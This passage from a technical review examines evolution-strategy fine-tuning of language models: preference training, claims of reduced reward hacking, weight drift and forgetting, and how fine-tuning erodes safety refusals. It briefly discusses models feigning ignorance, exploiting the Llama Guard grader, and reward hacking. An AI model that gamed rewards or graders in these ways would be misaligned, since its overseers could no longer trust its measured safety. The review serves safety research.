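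Researchers who use ES already take precautions of this kind. Park and colleagues, for example, set their rewards so that a model would not benefit from feigning ignorance, instead of relying on ES to avoid it.

### Many models for many preferences

Even an accurate reward can produce a narrow model if it averages over people who want different things. *EvoPref* addresses this by training a collection of models on three separate scores. A reward model measures helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard measures harmlessness, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, measure honesty. The experiments used Mistral-7B and 50 generations, not the Llama model and 200 generations that *The Deterministic Horizon* describes.

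In each generation, the program scores 32 sets of LoRA weights on the same prompts. It favours sets that no other set beats across the three scores and, among those, sets whose scores are unlike the others'. It creates new sets by adding noise and sometimes by blending two sets. An archive divides the possible score combinations into 1,000 cells and keeps at most one set for each, so a very cautious model and a very helpful one can both stay in the archive.

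*EvoPref* measures variety by coverage, the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. Its gradient-based baselines include DPO and ORPO, which train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The results are medians over 30 runs.

| Method | Coverage | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% | 89.2% |
| ORPO | 70.0% | 89.7% |
| CMA-ES, one combined score | 72.5% | 88.8% |
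| EvoPref | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% | – |
| EvoPref without the preference for unusual scores | 70.0% | – |

The last two rows show that most of the gain comes from keeping many different models rather than from avoiding gradients. Without either of its main devices for preserving variety, EvoPref did about as well as ORPO. CMA-ES, which also trains without backpropagation, was only 2.5 points ahead of ORPO on coverage and slightly behind it on safety. A developer could also train several models with gradients, each for a different balance of preferences. *EvoPref* cites work that does this and then blends the models' weights, but does not compare against it.

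The safety figures are harder to interpret because *EvoPref* used Llama Guard both to train the models and to grade their answers to 500 hostile prompts. A model that had learned to exploit Llama Guard's mistakes would have scored well too. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, the version that *EvoPref* selected for safety gave 91.2% safe answers, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. This is better evidence, but it compares a model chosen specifically for safety with an ordinary ORPO model.

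### Little testing on safety behaviour

Cognizant AI Lab's *A New Fine-Tuning Approach for LLMs Using Evolution Strategies* (2025), an article from Qiu's laboratory, reports "no observable reward hacking" and names safety alignment as a possible future use of ES. The revised paper by Qiu and colleagues goes further, arguing that models trained with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, and that non-experts could therefore fine-tune with less risk. The brevity experiment doesn't test this, since none of its ten prompts gives the model a reason to refuse. In their ICML 2026 poster, Qiu and colleagues still list less reward hacking among the advantages of ES.

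There are few independent tests of that claim, and little published work uses ES to train safety behaviour. The closest test of ES itself is the HH-RLHF experiment, where ES and LoRA-GRPO performed about equally well. Park and colleagues studied whether a model can report what it knows, which is one part of honesty, but not whether it would mislead a user to earn a reward. A direct test would train the same model with ES and with well-tuned GRPO on a reward with a known flaw, then compare the true quality of their answers at equal training reward. It would need to include both narrow and broad flaws because, if the neighbourhood argument is right, ES should have an advantage only on the narrow ones.

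## Drift of the weights and loss of other abilities

A developer who trains a finished model on a new task usually wants everything else about it to stay the same, including its refusals of dangerous requests. ES makes this harder because it keeps moving every weight at random, even in directions unrelated to the task. In most direct comparisons, models trained with ES have lost more of their other abilities than models trained with GRPO, typically a few percentage points. Larger populations, shorter runs or a steady pull towards the original weights prevent most of the loss. Nobody seems to have measured how ES affects refusals.

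### Why forgetting is a safety problem

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so training on one task can overwrite what it learned for another. McCloskey and Cohen described this in 1989, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

Safety training is vulnerable to forgetting because developers often fine-tune models that have already had it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded more often after harmless fine-tuning on school maths, sentiment classification or code. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to seriously damage safety. Choosing the examples with the least conflicting gradients helped, but more than 52% of attacks still succeeded.

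Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as ordinary forgetting, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* finds that general drift from fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that general forgetting can't fully explain the loss, because training also directly alters the internal directions that refusals depend on. But its experiment trained on ten deliberately harmful examples, so it is weaker evidence about harmless tasks. All these results come from training with gradients. If general drift is the main cause, ES should be a concern, because it moves the weights much further than gradient training does.

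### How far the weights wander

Suppose the reward is flat, so that no direction is better than any other. Because z-scoring fixes the length of each step, ES still moves each weight by a random amount with variance α²/N. Steps are independent, so their variances add up, and after T steps the variance for each weight is α²T/N. Summing over d weights gives

expected squared distance = α²Td/N

For a 7-billion-weight model with α = 0.0005, N = 30 and T = 500:

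α²T = 0.0005² × 500 = 0.000125

α²Td/N = 0.000125 × 7,000,000,000 / 30 ≈ 29,200

distance ≈ √29,200 ≈ 171

A typical weight ends up about 0.002 from where it started, twice the size of the noise ES adds to make each copy. Only a tiny part of this movement is useful. Even if every step moved the model by α in the same useful direction, 500 steps would move it only 0.25, measured across all the weights together.

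In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy and colleagues derived this formula and tested it on Qwen3-4B, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For 4 billion weights, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO, trained on the same tasks, moved the weights by 1.0 and 1.8. The large weight matrices followed the formula almost exactly, but the normalisation weights, which rescale signals between layers, did not. Ba and colleagues found that normalisation weights also accounted for 72 of the 100 largest changes that ES made to a 3-billion-weight Llama model.

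### The first report of forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 200 problems from each of four maths and reasoning tasks. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, usually by 3 or 4 points. The gap was much larger on Countdown with Llama, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. That GRPO score is also far above Qiu and colleagues' best reinforcement learning baseline.

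Abdi and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the Qwen model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, while they trained it on Countdown. With ES, the model had made nearly all its gains on Countdown by step 200, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed level when the model was trained with GRPO.

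The researchers blamed the loss of earlier abilities on the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. About 95% of the weights changed by less than 0.000001 under GRPO, but very few did under ES. The spread follows from the size, because a random walk that moves a typical weight by 0.002 will leave hardly any weight within 0.000001 of its starting value. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment covered only one model, one training task and one measure of earlier ability.

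### Four tasks in a row

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, maths, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. When they trained a separate model for each task, ES with 300 steps beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. With 100 steps, ES was ahead on three but 6.8 points behind on chemistry.

They then trained one model on all four tasks in turn. With 300 steps per task, ES clearly lost earlier skills. They describe ES with 100 steps per task as comparatively stable, but their detailed results are less reassuring:

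| Model and method | Countdown accuracy after training on it | After three more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ES | 74.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ES | 37.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The Qwen figures are averages of three runs, whose results varied widely for ES, and the Llama figures come from single runs. Limiting each task to 100 steps delays the drift but doesn't prevent it, since after four tasks, or 400 steps, the weights have drifted further than in a single 300-step run.

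Training with ES also reduced general knowledge, but it improved some other abilities. Over the four tasks, the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Training on the first two tasks with ES also raised chemistry accuracy from about 63% to 69% before any chemistry training.

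Hoy and colleagues also compared how ES and GRPO had changed the weights. The changes were almost at right angles, but models on the straight line between the two sets of weights performed about as well as those at either end. When the researchers moved a model's weights in the ES direction, its scores on MMLU and IFEval fell about as fast as in a random direction. They fell faster in the GRPO direction, so GRPO's changes do more damage to other abilities over the same distance. In practice, ES does more damage because it moves the weights roughly 90 times as far.

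GRPO had no KL penalty in these experiments, so the penalty cannot explain why GRPO forgot so little.

### Larger populations and a pull towards the start

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, ran the broadest comparison. Like Qiu and colleagues, they work at Cognizant. They trained four models on Countdown or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, and tested each on six other tasks. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those six tasks, in percentage points.

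| Trained on | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −3.2 | +3.1 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −5.2 | +0.5 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −4.4 | −1.3 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −2.2 | +1.3 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| ProofWriter | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −2.5 | −0.1 |
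| ProofWriter | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −3.9 | +1.9 |

Schweighofer and colleagues stress that GRPO can cause forgetting too. In the sixth row, for example, the GSM8K score fell 10 points after training with GRPO. But ES did worse in the other seven rows, so forgetting seems to be a larger problem for ES.

They also argue that the loss is a temporary drift in performance, because abilities often recover later in training. In their main example, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps and was back at its original level by step 500. However, over three runs with the same settings, accuracy ended 8.2 points down on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so a developer can't count on a recovery by the end of training.

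Their remedies are more convincing. The drift formula has the population size, N, in the denominator, so the weights should drift less when the population is larger. With 128 copies instead of 30, the average loss after Countdown training fell from 5.2 points to 0.6, and with 256 copies it disappeared. The gain on Countdown rose slightly. But larger populations have to generate more answers, which takes most of the time in ES. On eight H200 GPUs, a Countdown run with the 3-billion-weight model took about 4 hours with 30 copies, and a GRPO run took about 20. With 128 copies, the ES run would take about 17 hours and lose most of the time saved over GRPO.

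A cheaper remedy is Anchored Weight Decay. After each ES update, the program moves every weight a small part of the way back to its original value:

new weight = updated weight − αλ × (updated weight − original weight)

With α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, the pull removes 0.5% of the difference at each step, or about 1% of its variance. Each step also adds a fixed amount of new variance, so the total levels off at about 100 steps' worth. The model then stays about as far from its starting point as it would be after 100 steps without the pull, however long training lasts. After 500 steps, that is 45% of the distance it would have reached without the pull. The formula gives 48% for 128 copies, and Schweighofer and colleagues did find that the two methods ended at similar distances.

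The pull toward the original weights cut the average loss from 5.2 points to 1.0. It also acts on useful changes, and the gain on Countdown fell from 45.3 points to 43.8. A second version, which reduces each weight's difference from its original value by a fixed amount, had similar results. The program must keep a copy of the original weights, but it can store them in ordinary memory and fetch them one layer at a time, which made training only 1% to 2% slower. The same settings also reduced forgetting on average with Llama and with ProofWriter. Too strong a pull prevents the model from learning the new task, so the paper suggests starting with a high λ and lowering it until the new task no longer suffers.

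### How much drift is too much?

Unlike the other groups, Ba and colleagues found that their ES models kept most of their other abilities, even though the weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as those of their GRPO models. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues had observed overfitting, since a training set of 200 problems is easy to memorize.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on 200 problems and prevented most of the loss without adding more. The models in the two studies probably drifted by different amounts. Ba and colleagues report that about 78% of the changed weights in their three GSM8K-trained models moved by no more than 0.001. If the changes follow a bell curve, the typical change was about 0.0008 per weight, less than half of the 0.002 that Qiu and colleagues' settings produce in 500 steps.

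The next table compares this figure with the drift calculated from the other groups' settings. The last column gives the change in percentage points on tasks outside training, which differed between studies.

| Training run | Typical drift per weight | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Schweighofer and colleagues, 256 copies | 0.0007 | +0.3 |
| Ba and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0008 | −0.5 |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, 30 copies with pull | 0.0009 | −1.0 |
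| Schweighofer and colleagues, 128 copies | 0.0010 | −0.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues, after one task | 0.0014 | −0.5 |
| Schweighofer and colleagues, 30 copies | 0.0020 | −5.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues, after four tasks | 0.0027 | −3.7 |

Losses were small when drift was up to about 0.0014 and larger from 0.002. With so few models, this is only a rough guide. Drift isn't the only influence, since the 3-billion-weight Qwen model lost only 1.3 points after training on ProofWriter, even though its drift was also 0.002. But the table suggests that the studies conflict less than their titles imply.

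Long training and small populations appear to be two causes of the same problem. Doubling the population size N halves the squared drift. Halving the learning rate α and taking twice as many steps has the same effect, with about the same expected useful progress. Both methods require generating twice as many answers. The drift comes from ES itself, because its updates stay the same size even when there is nothing left to learn, while GRPO's updates stop.

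Unneeded changes could also be removed after training. Ba and colleagues reset every weight that had changed by less than a threshold and found that accuracy on the trained task held up until they had reset most of the changes. They conclude that a small share of larger changes produces most of the improvement. However, the sizes of the changes look much like those of a random walk. In the 7-billion-weight model, the largest 7% of changes, those above 0.0015, made up 37% of the squared distance, and under a bell curve the largest 7% would make up 35%. Resetting a random selection of weights would show whether the largest changes matter more than the others.

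### Does a smaller search space help?

ESSA adjusts only a few thousand numbers, so it cannot drift in billions of irrelevant directions. That should limit forgetting, but none of these forgetting studies tested ESSA. We can't infer it from the drift formula either, because ESSA takes much larger steps and each number it adjusts affects a whole weight matrix.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of gradient-based training in which Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA limits forgetting only to the extent that it also learns less. In some settings, high-rank LoRA forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. ESSA might therefore protect other abilities partly by learning less. On IFEval, it learned less than GRPO applied to all weights.

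### What drift might do to refusals

Qiu and colleagues claim that ES protects a model's guardrails, partly because they found low KL divergence, but they measured it only on prompts similar to those used in training. Schweighofer and colleagues confirm that ES with 30 copies changes outputs less than GRPO on the trained task, but find that it usually changes them more on other tasks. This matters for guardrails because a request for help with a crime is another task for a model trained on arithmetic. With larger populations or the pull, the changes on other tasks were about as small as GRPO's. However, Schweighofer and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, and they name safety as a question for future work.

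The theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is more favourable to ES. It measures safety loss by how much less probability the model gives to the desired answers. For a small step of length η in a random direction, the expected loss is

η² / 2d × tr F

where F is a matrix that records how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts depend on each direction in the weights, and tr F is the total over all directions. If we treat the whole ES drift as one such step and replace η² with α²Td/N, d cancels:

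expected loss ≈ (α²T / 2N) × tr F

Most of the total distance of 171 lies in directions that hardly affect refusals, so the distance alone is not alarming. By this formula, the loss is proportional to the number of steps and falls as the population grows.

According to the same theory, gradient descent can do worse. Its first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss can gradually turn it towards them. Under certain conditions, the safety loss then grows early on at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, which increases 16-fold when the time doubles. This doesn't prove that ES is safer, because the actual loss also depends on constants that nobody has measured for ES. The small useful part of each ES update also follows a slope, so curvature could turn it towards the sensitive directions too.

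The random-step formula also holds only near the starting weights, and further out the damage may be sudden. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that aligned models have a "safety basin", and the result held for both safety measures and both sets of harmful requests it tested. *AsFT* (2025) defines this basin as the region where random weight changes up to a certain size keep the rate of successful attacks below a chosen threshold. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as safe inside the basin and unsafe outside it. If the basin has a sharp edge, a model could refuse harmful requests as usual for most of an ES run and then stop refusing them.

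Researchers could get a first estimate of the risk without any further training. Since ES drift is nearly random, they could add random noise of 0.002 per weight to an aligned model and count how many harmful requests it still refuses. Repeating the count on a model that ES had moved equally far would show whether the useful part of the updates does any further damage.
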